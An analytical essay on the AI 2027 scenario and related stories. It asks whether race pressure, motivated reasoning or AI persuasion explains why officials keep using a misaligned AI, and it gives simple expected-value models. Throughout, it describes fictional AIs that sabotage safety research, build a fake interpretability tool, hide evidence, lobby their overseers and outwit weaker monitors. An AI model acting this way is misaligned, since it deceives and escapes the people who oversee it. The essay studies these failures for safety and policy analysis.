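# Why humans give in to misaligned AI in recent takeover stories: race pressure or AI persuasion

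## What the question is and which stories raise it

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues released on 3 April 2025 as their best guess at how artificial intelligence might develop. In the autumn of 2027, researchers at a fictional American AI company warn their bosses, and then a joint committee of executives and government officials, that the AI doing most of the company's research may be working against them. In one of the two endings, the committee keeps using the AI, and by the middle of 2030 almost everyone is dead.

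The committee could have stopped but didn't, even though its members had heard the evidence and presumably did not want to die. The scenario contains several possible explanations: China is close behind, the people deciding would lose power by slowing down, and the AI is extremely good at lobbying.

Why humans give in to the AI matters outside fiction because different causes need different remedies. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with the lead author, say millions have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance. The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). Such a treaty would directly address the fear of losing to a rival, but it would do less about executives who want to believe their product is safe, or about an AI that already influences them.

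### The scenario and its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, left in 2024 in a public split, and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote their drafts to make them engaging. In a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said the first version dates from early 2024, more than a year before publication.

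The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, and on comments from more than 100 people. (The counts vary slightly. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists "more than a dozen" exercises informing the scenario and over 30 iterations in all.) In an exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out events from April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that outdoes the best programmers and China has stolen it. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not in others, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

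The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same branching point and wrote a slowdown ending, based on what they thought would most likely leave humans in control. They endorse the choice to slow down but do not recommend the rest of that ending as a plan. Lifland says they also tried to write a happier version that would hold up even if a delay of two or three months were too short to solve the technical problem, but they had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic.

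In the story, OpenBrain, the leading American company, uses its AI models to speed up AI research, and China's DeepCent follows some months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the model Agent-2, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, tends to tell its makers what they want to hear. Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed, has its own goals and plans to build a successor that will serve it instead of the company. Agent-3 finds signs of this in September. A memo leaks to the *New York Times*, and the White House and the company set up an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. In the race ending, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins over the company, then the government, then the armed forces. The American and Chinese AIs, neither of which wants what its makers intended,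 strike a sham peace deal, cover much of the world in robot factories, and kill nearly all humans with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the links between Agent-4's copies, catches them in contradictory lies, shuts them down and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The company eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee.

Alexander, Lifland and the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, emphasize different causes when they explain its race ending. In Alexander's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an arms race motivates both countries to cut corners on safety. A plot summary by the AI Futures Project also mentions China, but adds that the evidence was "speculative but frightening" and that the officials and executives making the decision stood to lose a lot of power by slowing down. Lifland, retelling the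 story to Filan in 2026, said that the AIs spread through the company and government because they were so capable, and "maybe" through a bit of persuasion. These accounts are compatible, but they do not settle how much each factor contributes.

### Terms

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers tried to give it, but it isn't necessarily hostile. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is misaligned because it tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them.

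A warning sign is evidence, short of proof, that an AI may be misaligned. OpenBrain has two main ones. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety-research tasks, as if they had been quietly sabotaging the work and the noise had disrupted the sabotage. And probes, detectors that researchers train to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. Both signs could have innocent explanations. Probes give false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about takeover for its legitimate work on safety. Because neither sign is proof, the people in charge have room to disagree.

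Capitulation here means that people who could stop or restrict an AI choose to let it continue, or to give it more power, despite warning signs. This excludes cases where an AI breaks out of its data centre, where it fools everybody so well that no warning signs appear, or where people can no longer stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, so by their account refusing would not have saved the generals who hand over weapons in 2028. The generals don't know that, and their reasons are still worth examining.

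Race pressure is the pressure people feel to continue when they expect a rival country or company to take the lead if they stop. They can feel it even if the rival is further behind than they think. The rivals in the story include American companies, which start three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence less strictly when one wants its conclusion to be true, and more strictly when one doesn't. An executive who believes the AI is dangerous and sells it anyway is acting from greed, not motivated reasoning. An executive engages in motivated reasoning when he accepts a weak safety test because the company would lose its lead if the AI failed. OpenBrain's leadership, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as "all-too-easily convinced" that quick fixes had worked, seems to fit this description. Race pressure can produce the same bias, because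 someone who is frightened of China has a strong reason to hope that the AI is safe.

Persuasion is changing what people believe or choose through argument, advice, selected evidence or personal appeal. Superpersuasion is persuasion more effective than the best humans can manage. The word has a strong sense, the power to convince anyone of anything, and a weak sense, being more persuasive than the best lobbyists and advisers. Even those lobbyists and advisers achieve a great deal, though they fail to convince plenty of people.

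Much of the scorn for superpersuasion is aimed at the strong sense of the term, which *AI 2027* does not use. *AI 2027* leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and deliberately does not depict it. Its AI, Agent-5, does ordinary office politics and lobbying, but much better than the best human. There is now some evidence outside fiction for superpersuasion in the weak sense. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding in its title, based on 18,978 conversations comparing AI systems with a range of human persuaders. That result may not carry over to a cabinet secretary with hostile advisers. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it might not have to carry over very far, because an AI that won over the head of one leading AI company would gain access to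 close to a billion users and to code that runs nearly everywhere.

### Persuasion, concealment and fabricated evidence

An AI can also get its way by controlling what people know. It can conceal evidence, as Agent-4 does when it pretends that its research is too complicated for humans to follow, because a clear explanation might teach them how to control it. It can also fabricate evidence that it is safe, by producing false test results or fake tools. Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, a program that is supposed to reveal what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but then wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

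One way to tell these apart is to ask what would have protected the person deciding. A more sceptical listener or a second adviser with different interests would help against persuasion. Scepticism does much less against a fake instrument that passes every check, because the evidence will lead even a careful judge to the wrong answer. Only an independent way of testing would help, and OpenBrain has few left once its AIs do all the research. Some cases fit both categories. An adviser who mentions only the convenient facts is persuading by selection, and this amounts to concealment if nobody else can get at the inconvenient ones.

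In the scenario's November 2027, Agent-5 makes sure that the committee never sees evidence that would alarm it, and supplies reassuring evidence, including the fake tool. Kokotajlo and colleagues call all of this persuasion, remarking that "as persuasion tasks go", it was not particularly difficult, but a good part of it was not persuasion as defined here.

Critics and defenders of the scenario can talk past each other for the same reason. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a critique doubting that a superintelligent AI could so easily finish humanity off. One commenter summarised it as taking the AI's tools in turn: biotechnology, hacking and persuasion. On that view, the AI uses persuasion in the last stage, and people could defend themselves, for instance with personal AIs loyal to them. Kokotajlo (2025), replying in *Vitalik's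 Response to AI 2027*, starts from a point where company and government leaders already trust the AI. He argues that suspicious employees would be unable to tell an evil AI from one that behaves reasonably, if not quite as they'd like, or would at least be unable to convince enough colleagues. That is mostly a problem of missing evidence, so Kokotajlo could be right that the humans lose even if Buterin is right that people can resist a persuasive machine.

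### What it means to call something the cause

A factor is needed for a decision if the decision would change without it, and sufficient if the decision would follow from it alone. The obvious test is to take a factor out of the story, leave the rest unchanged, and ask whether the people involved would still make the same choice.

The test can mislead when it is applied to one factor at a time. For example, fear of China and the wish to protect a job that depends on the AI might each be enough to make an official keep it running. Removing either factor alone would not change the decision, so each would seem unnecessary, even though the official would stop if both were gone. When two factors may each be enough, a reader has to remove them separately and then together.

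The result of a removal test also depends on exactly what is removed. Removing China from *AI 2027* leaves OpenBrain's American competitors in place, so race pressure shrinks but doesn't disappear. *AI 2027* runs a small removal test of its own when it says that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 had only the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. If that is right, the story doesn't need superhuman persuasion. But a typical lobbyist still persuades people, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the AI did no lobbying at all.

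The two endings make a poor experiment, because both begin from the same facts and the authors changed the outcome of the vote without removing a cause. They attribute the slowdown to public pressure and the committee's own fears of misalignment, but the public is just as angry and the White House just as nervous before the race ending. The endings do suggest that the authors saw the decision as close. In a close decision, almost any small influence can change the result, so several factors may turn out to be needed at once. Later decisions, when the AI has a record of success and many friends, may be harder to change.

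All of this tests a story, which shows what its writers find plausible, not what would happen. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to pick the most likely course for the big things, such as misalignment and government involvement, but then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He put the particular goals they gave the AI at perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely. The team kept some features because changing them was too much work. The story has a single dominant company because the industry looked that way in early 2024. Closer to publication, the team had begun to think that several companies might be nearly tied, but they did not change the story. This is a problem for measuring race pressure, which depends on how many rivals there are and how close they are.

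Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to give the humans in their story a warning, though they think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming. Without that warning, there would have been no capitulation to explain.

### Other stories

Stories by other writers provide a partial check on one team's assumptions. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, an AI turns to violence early. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future* is one of the detailed scenarios that Alexander credits as predecessors of *AI 2027*. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* spreads power among several AIs instead of giving one company a clear lead. David Abecassis wrote an alternative branch of *AI 2027*.

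These writers know one another's work. Veld wrote his scenario while the *AI 2027* team was mentoring him, Abecassis contributed ideas to the team's early drafts, and the AI Futures Project named Clymer's and L Rudolf L's stories as examples of what would earn its $2,500 prize for alternative scenarios. If they all blame the same cause, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

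## Competition with China and rival companies as a reason to continue

In *AI 2027*, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 doubt the evidence against it and say China would take the lead if OpenBrain stopped. *AI 2027* gives enough numbers to check the claim about China.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 10 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power by August 2027. American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20. With AI help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) 25 times as fast as it would without it, making about two years of progress in a month. The Chinese company DeepCent improves its algorithms 10 times as fast as it would without AI. DeepCent is two months behind, and new American limits on chip exports make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

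DeepCent is losing, but American officials are understandably still frightened. At OpenBrain's speed, two months of research is worth about four years at the ordinary pace, and defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks. The White House believes it must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically.

American competitors matter less. In early 2026, several public models catch up with OpenBrain's Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. But in July 2027 the trailing companies realise they can't keep up and lobby for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. In the story's summary of the October debate over Agent-4, neither side mentions these companies.

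### From the September warnings to the October vote

In September, OpenBrain's researchers have two warning signs about Agent-4, the noise result and the probe alarms. They have also tested their methods on deliberately misaligned models and couldn't reliably detect or correct the misalignment. That doesn't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, but it means a clean test result would be weak evidence that it is aligned. The researchers argue, roughly, that they are seeing signs of a scheming AI even though they would have trouble spotting one.

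Sceptical colleagues reply that the signs may be false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 probably couldn't do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside a secure data centre. This reply seems weak, because Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and is much smarter than Agent-3.

The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until they can run more tests. They want to bring back Agent-3 to design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Pausing unilaterally could give China the lead and, with it, "control over the future".

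The safety team wanted OpenBrain to fall back on Agent-3, which was not quite a pause. In June, with Agent-3 doing most of the work, OpenBrain's research multiplier was already 10, the same as DeepCent's in August. OpenBrain would still have been moving about as fast as its rival, though it would have spent part of its effort on making a model safer instead of more capable. Its lead would probably have shrunk, as it does in the ending where the committee votes to slow down, but by these figures it wouldn't have disappeared immediately.

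In October the researchers' memo leaks, and the public first learns about Agent-4 from an article that also describes its abilities in bioweapons, persuasion and office work. Congress issues subpoenas, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins them. But the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that an arms race is under way and that America has to be first.

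The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing the CEO, but backs off when employees protest. It is worried about misalignment, but also about job losses and a private company becoming too powerful.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks. They say that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. They want the company to stop all internal use of it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still only two months behind. They argue that America could slow down and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both seem extreme and unlikely. The CEO, pretending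 to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

The committee had other options. In August the White House had drawn up a plan to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The plan would have raised OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 percent to 50, five times DeepCent's share. Officials and OpenBrain had also agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anything suspicious turned up. China had approached American diplomats about an arms control treaty in August, before it joined the public calls for a pause.

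The committee heard that slowing down would mean losing the lead unless America did something drastic, though the government's own plans suggested that this was too pessimistic. Even so, this may not have been a reason for anyone to vote differently. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to stop, and two months is very little time to negotiate a treaty that both sides can verify. Taking over the other companies' data centres would also need a good deal of cooperation from their bosses.

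### A break-even model

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to separate fear of China from doubts about the evidence. Nobody in the story does this calculation.

Let p be the chance that the AI is misaligned, and c the chance that continuing with a misaligned AI ends in takeover. Let r be the chance that pausing hands the rival the lead. T is the harm of a takeover, and R is the harm of the rival winning. The expected harm of continuing is p·c·T and the expected harm of pausing is r·R, so continuing looks better when

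p·c·T < r·R

The break-even value of p is therefore r·R ÷ (c·T). If c is 0.8, r is 0.5, and a takeover is ten times as bad as a Chinese victory (T = 10R), the break-even p is 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25 percent. A committee member who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Agent-4 is misaligned should then vote to continue, and one who thinks the chance is 10 percent should vote to stop.

The case for continuing gets much stronger if the rival's AI might take over as well. Suppose a Chinese lead would end in AI takeover 40 percent of the time. The harm of losing the lead then rises from R to 0.4T + 0.6R, which is 4.6R, and the break-even p rises to 28.75 percent. This possibility matters in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent's AI is misaligned.

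But if c is 0.8 for both AIs, a 40 percent chance of takeover implies a 50 percent chance that the Chinese AI is misaligned. DeepCent has been building on the stolen Agent-2, so it would be odd to think OpenBrain's AI is far less likely to be misaligned than DeepCent's. If the two are equally likely to be misaligned, the break-even p is only about 11.4 percent.

| Assumption | Break-even p |
|---|---|
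| Starting numbers: c = 0.8, r = 0.5, T = 10R | 6.25% |
| Pausing is certain to hand over the lead (r = 1) | 12.5% |
| Pausing rarely hands over the lead (r = 0.1) | 1.25% |
| Monitoring usually stops a misaligned AI (c = 0.2) | 25% |
| A Chinese lead ends in takeover 40% of the time | 28.75% |
| A Chinese victory is as bad as a takeover (R = T) | 62.5% |

Race pressure affects r and R. The closer the rival is, and the worse its victory would be, the more risk of misalignment a person should accept. Bias and persuasion mainly affect a person's estimate of p, the risk of misalignment. If an executive accepts a weak safety test, or an AI adviser reassures an official, that estimate falls, and the executive or official may vote to continue even though the break-even point hasn't changed.

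The vote looks the same in both cases, but different things would change it. Someone who continues out of fear of China should be willing to stop if China verifiably stops too. Someone who thinks Agent-4 is safe needs better evidence that it isn't. (The division isn't perfect. An AI can exaggerate the Chinese threat as well as hide its own goals, and fear of China can itself bias a person's estimate of p.)

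The CEO's compromise is attractive in these terms because more safety training should lower p, better monitoring should lower c, and working at almost full speed keeps the lead. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how well the fixes work. On the starting numbers, a member who began with p at 25 percent would need the extra training to remove three quarters of the risk.

The story doesn't give the members' estimates, but by November the committee had decided that things were "probably fine". (The story places this decision "months ago", though by its own calendar it was only weeks.) This suggests that most of the majority weren't knowingly gambling on a dangerous AI to stay ahead of China. But someone who thinks things are probably fine can still see a 20 or 30 percent chance that they aren't, and on the starting numbers that is far too high to justify continuing.

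The size of r also depends on what sort of pause people have in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral pause, whatever the supporter says. Alexander, who wrote it, has also argued against unilateral pauses. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) complains that Alexander attacked a weak version. In the version Irving prefers, a company stops its most advanced training, moves staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if others don't follow.

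This limits r, because the company can start again before its lead is gone. A two-week trial would have used up at most about a quarter of OpenBrain's lead. If that brought r down to 0.1, the break-even p would be 1.25 percent, and even a member who was fairly confident in Agent-4 should have voted for the trial. Two weeks might not have been enough to settle anything, but in the slowdown ending, investigators get decisive evidence by questioning isolated copies of Agent-4, which doesn't seem to take long.

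### The Chinese offer in November

In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the Americans keep racing as the danger of losing shrinks, although they should become more willing to stop if fear of losing is what drives them. In November, OpenBrain has Agent-5 and DeepCent has fallen to three months behind. China's leader is desperate for a slowdown that both countries agree to, because he understands that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public supports talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race continues.

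This is hard to see as fear of losing. A wider lead lowers r, and a treaty that also stops China should lower it much further, though not to zero, because China might cheat. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the model, it is rational for America unless the treaty is very easy to cheat on or p is very small.

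The question from OpenBrain's leaders points to another motive, which is that they expect to win and don't want to give that up. The model so far counts only harms, so it needs another term. Let W be the value of the victory that a pause would forfeit. Continuing now looks better when

p·c·T < r·R + W

Suppose the treaty lowers r to 0.1, and winning would be half as good as losing would be bad, so W = 0.5R. The break-even p is then 7.5 percent, higher than the original 6.25 percent, even though most of the danger from China has gone. Ambition has replaced fear as the main reason to continue, though the people involved can still call it the race with China.

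Fear of China may also have played a part in the refusal. Three months is still a short lead, and AI 2027 mentions China's closeness when explaining why the committee is so ready to trust Agent-5. Officials might also want to end the contest so that they never have to worry about it again, a hope Agent-5 encourages by offering the prospect of a decisive victory in the arms race. But nobody in the scene asks whether China would cheat or whether America could check. And in August, when the lead was smaller, American officials already preferred extending it to signing treaties. The refusal seems to come mostly from a wish to win, and partly from fear.

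In the comments on *AGI probably not 2027*, a discussion of a critical review, one of the scenario's authors gives a less flattering explanation, describing the government in the race ending as incompetent and bumbling, an institution that corporate lobbyists and CEOs capture and override. That fits the November scene, where the President hears the argument for continuing from OpenBrain's leaders, who stand to lose a good deal of power if the project stops.

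The fictional treaty would apparently freeze China three months behind, and China's leader wants it anyway because he is scared. A real Chinese government might not offer such a treaty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. If Salib is right, a real president would face a harder bargain and have a better reason to refuse it out of fear of losing. Kokotajlo's team evidently thinks some bargain is possible, since it built *AI 2040*, the policy roadmap he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, around one.

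### Readers who see mainly a race

SE Gyges, who wrote the critical review, thinks readers take *AI 2027* as a cautionary tale about competition with China and miss the warning about unsafe AI. Gyges blames the rewriting that made the scenario entertaining, because the thriller plot about the arms race distracts readers from everything else.

The main example is Vice President Vance's conversation with the columnist Ross Douthat in RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat asked Vance, who had read the scenario, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether, if America paused and China didn't, "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

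Vance doubts that China would stop, which bears on r, and he describes a Chinese victory as enslavement, which puts R near T. If R equals T, the break-even p is 62.5 percent. Someone with these beliefs could think an AI was more likely than not misaligned and still vote to keep using it, without being biased about the evidence or persuaded by the AI. This is the strongest case that race pressure alone can cause capitulation, and it comes from a real official.

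It's less clear that *AI 2027* gave Vance the idea. Someone who replied to Gyges pointed out that American policymakers have treated new technologies as contests with China for over a decade, and saw it as progress that Vance didn't rule out a pause. Gyges answered that politicians who have to choose between pausing and beating China will reject the pause every time. The person who replied is probably right about where Vance's view came from, but Gyges has a point about the choice, because the October committee is given much the same one and rejects the pause.

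Gyges also objects that only American AI ever has a chance of turning out safe in *AI 2027*, which makes safety equivalent to an American victory. This goes a bit far, since an American AI helps to kill nearly everyone in the race ending. But *AI 2027* does make the case for racing stronger by making DeepCent's AI misaligned, as the 40 percent example shows. A speaker on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, makes the related complaint that *AI 2027* is among the scenarios that "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help to bring it about by describing it.

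Max Harms thinks the real race will be fiercer than the one in *AI 2027*. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* gives only Harms's own views. Harms calls it "very wrong" to imagine one American company leading by three months or more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together, and ideas spread between them when researchers change jobs, publish results or talk at parties. Harms expects no clear front-runner by August 2027 and wouldn't be surprised if China were level or even ahead by then, with better algorithms making up for its shortage of chips.

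When competitors are closer together, r rises, but not equally for everyone. If three American companies are within weeks of each other, one that stops will almost certainly lose its place, so its executives feel a lot of race pressure. Government officials have less reason to mind if one company falls behind, because the lead stays in America. They would feel the same pressure only if China were also close, as Harms expects. *AI 2027* has a single dominant company, so it probably understates how much American rivals would push executives to continue.

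Harms also expects plenty of alarms, all ambiguous enough that people in power learn to ignore them, while the race makes them feel they have no time to stop and think. On that view, competition changes the stakes and also makes people worse at judging p. Harms is also pessimistic about pauses, because a country that goes back to older models will get overtaken, and if both countries stop, some developers will take their models elsewhere. Only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and Harms thinks that would be extremely hard to achieve. Yet Harms remarks that the game is basically over once Agent-5 can influence the people who control it, and right after that picks out this line from the November scene: "Why stop when we are winning?"

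Kokotajlo discussed the question in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel, the host, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They differ mainly on how fast AI will advance. Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees more than a 50 percent chance. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially.

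If loss of control is more likely than not, p·c is above one half. Pausing then looks better even to someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover, as long as the pause has no more than an even chance of giving China the lead. Erdil could accept this reasoning and still want to wait, because he thinks the dangerous AI is probably further off.

According to Patel's summary, they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a good outcome will require a global treaty. Hostility makes a treaty less likely, which keeps r high. American officials who treat China as an enemy therefore add to the race pressure they give as their reason for not stopping.

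## Profit, power and motivated reasoning among the people in charge

Even without competition from China, OpenBrain would have investors to satisfy and American rivals to beat, and its executives would lose power by slowing down. *AI 2027* spends less time on these incentives than on the arms race, but it includes them from the start.

### What slowing down would cost

By early 2026, the AI Futures Project's fictional company is worth $1 trillion. That year it takes in $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing power alone, so it presumably needs investors who expect much better models. It would be awkward to tell them that the best model may be working against the company.

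The government benefits from the boom as well. The stock market rises 30 percent in 2026, with OpenBrain and the chipmaker Nvidia among the biggest gainers, and in August 2027 the White House points to the market to placate a public that dislikes AI. When the President considers nationalising OpenBrain, he defers to advisers who are tech industry leaders, and they tell him it would destroy the source of the wealth.

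American competitors affect at least one important decision. In July 2027 they release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model only a week before release. Their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous, because after some extra training on public data it can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain releases it anyway and relies on keeping the weights on its own servers, although Chinese spies stole Agent-2's weights five months earlier. The danger here is misuse, not misalignment, so the release isn't capitulation as defined in this report. But OpenBrain is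 responding to American companies, and would have the same reason to hurry without Chinese competition.

OpenBrain also puts speed ahead of keeping its work away from China. In early 2026 its executives know that a theft of Agent-1 could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent. About 5 percent of the staff work on security, but the company mostly blocks any of their policies that could slow research down. This seems inconsistent with being terrified of China, although an executive could say that moving fast is the best way to beat it.

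The people deciding whether to keep using Agent-4 also have personal reasons to continue. OpenBrain's leaders sit on the Oversight Committee, so they vote on their own project, and AI 2027 lists the power that they and senior defence officials would lose as one of the pressures on the decision. The White House has just considered replacing the CEO, who would probably be in more trouble if the company's main product turned out to be scheming. Defence officials have been buying OpenBrain's services since late 2026 and see its hacking abilities as a critical military advantage. That advantage would be worth less without China as an opponent, so the officials would have less at stake, while the executives would keep most of their reasons to continue.

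By December, individual careers depend on the AI too. Some officials and business people refuse to use Agent-5, and rivals who use it outperform them. A politician who distrusts the AI therefore has to worry about losing to a rival who uses it, whatever China is doing.

Greed alone doesn't explain much of the executives' behavior, because an AI takeover would kill them too. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance of that would need strange priorities to continue for the sake of a share price. Some people might accept a 2 or 3 percent chance in return for enormous wealth and power. But for most executives, profit and power probably matter because they make it easier to believe the risk is small.

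### How a wish becomes a belief

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gives the standard psychological account of how this happens. People who want an accurate answer use the methods of reasoning they think are most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it, usually without noticing.

People can't believe whatever they want, though. According to Kunda, they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search their memories for supporting facts and combine them into new theories. A student who wants to believe in a successful future may remember good marks more readily than bad ones, and then work out why people with a similar personality tend to do well. The student feels objective, and doesn't realise they could have drawn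 on the same memory to argue the opposite. People often accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong.

Ambiguous evidence therefore gives bias the most room. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much room there can be. In odds form, Bayes' rule for two independent warning signs is

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂

where each L is how many times more likely the sign is if the AI is scheming than if it isn't. Suppose a committee member starts with a 2 percent chance that Agent-4 is scheming, and thinks that the noise result and the probe alarms are each three times as likely from a schemer. The member's estimate rises to about 15.5 percent. A colleague who starts from the same 2 percent but thinks each sign is only 1.2 times as likely from a schemer ends up at 2.9 percent. With the starting numbers in the break-even model, which put the threshold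 at 6.25 percent, one should vote to stop and the other to continue.

Nobody at OpenBrain knows the right value of L, because nobody has a large collection of schemers and non-schemers to test the probes on. An executive who prefers 1.2 can defend it by pointing out that the probes give false alarms. That choice would be much harder to defend if investigators had caught Agent-4 in contradictory lies.

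Oversight helped in some of the experiments Kunda reviews. People who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in two of these studies, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. Time pressure made the biases worse.

OpenBrain's executives had studied the evidence and argued about it in September, before there was a committee to answer to. The government members were less familiar with it, so the committee may have improved their judgment more. All of them were deciding while Agent-4 made about a year of progress every week. These experiments mostly involved tasks such as rating essays and judging a simulated murder trial, so they are only a rough guide to how a national security committee would behave.

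### How OpenBrain handles doubts

Well before Agent-4 exists, OpenBrain gets into the habit of citing safety to justify what it already wants to do. Safety researchers had long worried about AI that does AI research, mainly because a company using it internally might lose track of what was happening. OpenBrain instead cites the danger as a reason not to tell the public. In January 2027 its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company "responsibly" keeps the model private and uses it for AI research, as it wanted to do anyway. This could be plain cynicism, since the executives may not believe their own explanation.

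In April, the company is deciding how far to trust Agent-3. According to the AI Futures Project, the general attitude is that the methods seem to work and "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying." Agent-3 may have absorbed the company's rules or may be biding its time, and its behaviour fits both theories. Most people with access to the project choose the first, more comfortable theory because they have no specific evidence against it. During honesty training, Agent-3 is caught lying less often, which could mean it has become either more honest or better at lying.

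Putting the burden of proof on doubters is sometimes reasonable, because a company can't disprove every worry before it acts. But the doubters at OpenBrain can't meet that burden, because they can't read the model's goals directly or determine them from its behaviour.

In May, new security rules require clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will leak. By October, it has perhaps ten alignment researchers on the project. Executives can then truthfully say that most of their colleagues aren't worried.

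After the October vote, the company changes Agent-4's written rules and retrains it a little with a new technique, and the warning signs go away. Its leaders take this as evidence that they have reduced the risk, but the safety team's experiments on deliberately misaligned models had already shown that such fixes could fail unnoticed. Suppose the signs would disappear 90 percent of the time if Agent-4 were harmless, and 80 percent of the time if it were a schemer that had learned what sets off the alarms. Their disappearance should then lower an estimated 15.5 percent chance that Agent-4 is a schemer to about 14 percent. Lowering the estimate to nearly zero would be a mistake, and a very convenient one for the company's leaders.

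Evidence against Agent-4 keeps accumulating. The older AIs flag some of its statements about its research as suspicious, and the alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores along with the many it already has. Cost-cutting also weakens the monitoring. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a dumber AI, so Agent-2 does most of the monitoring of Agent-5, which is far beyond its understanding.

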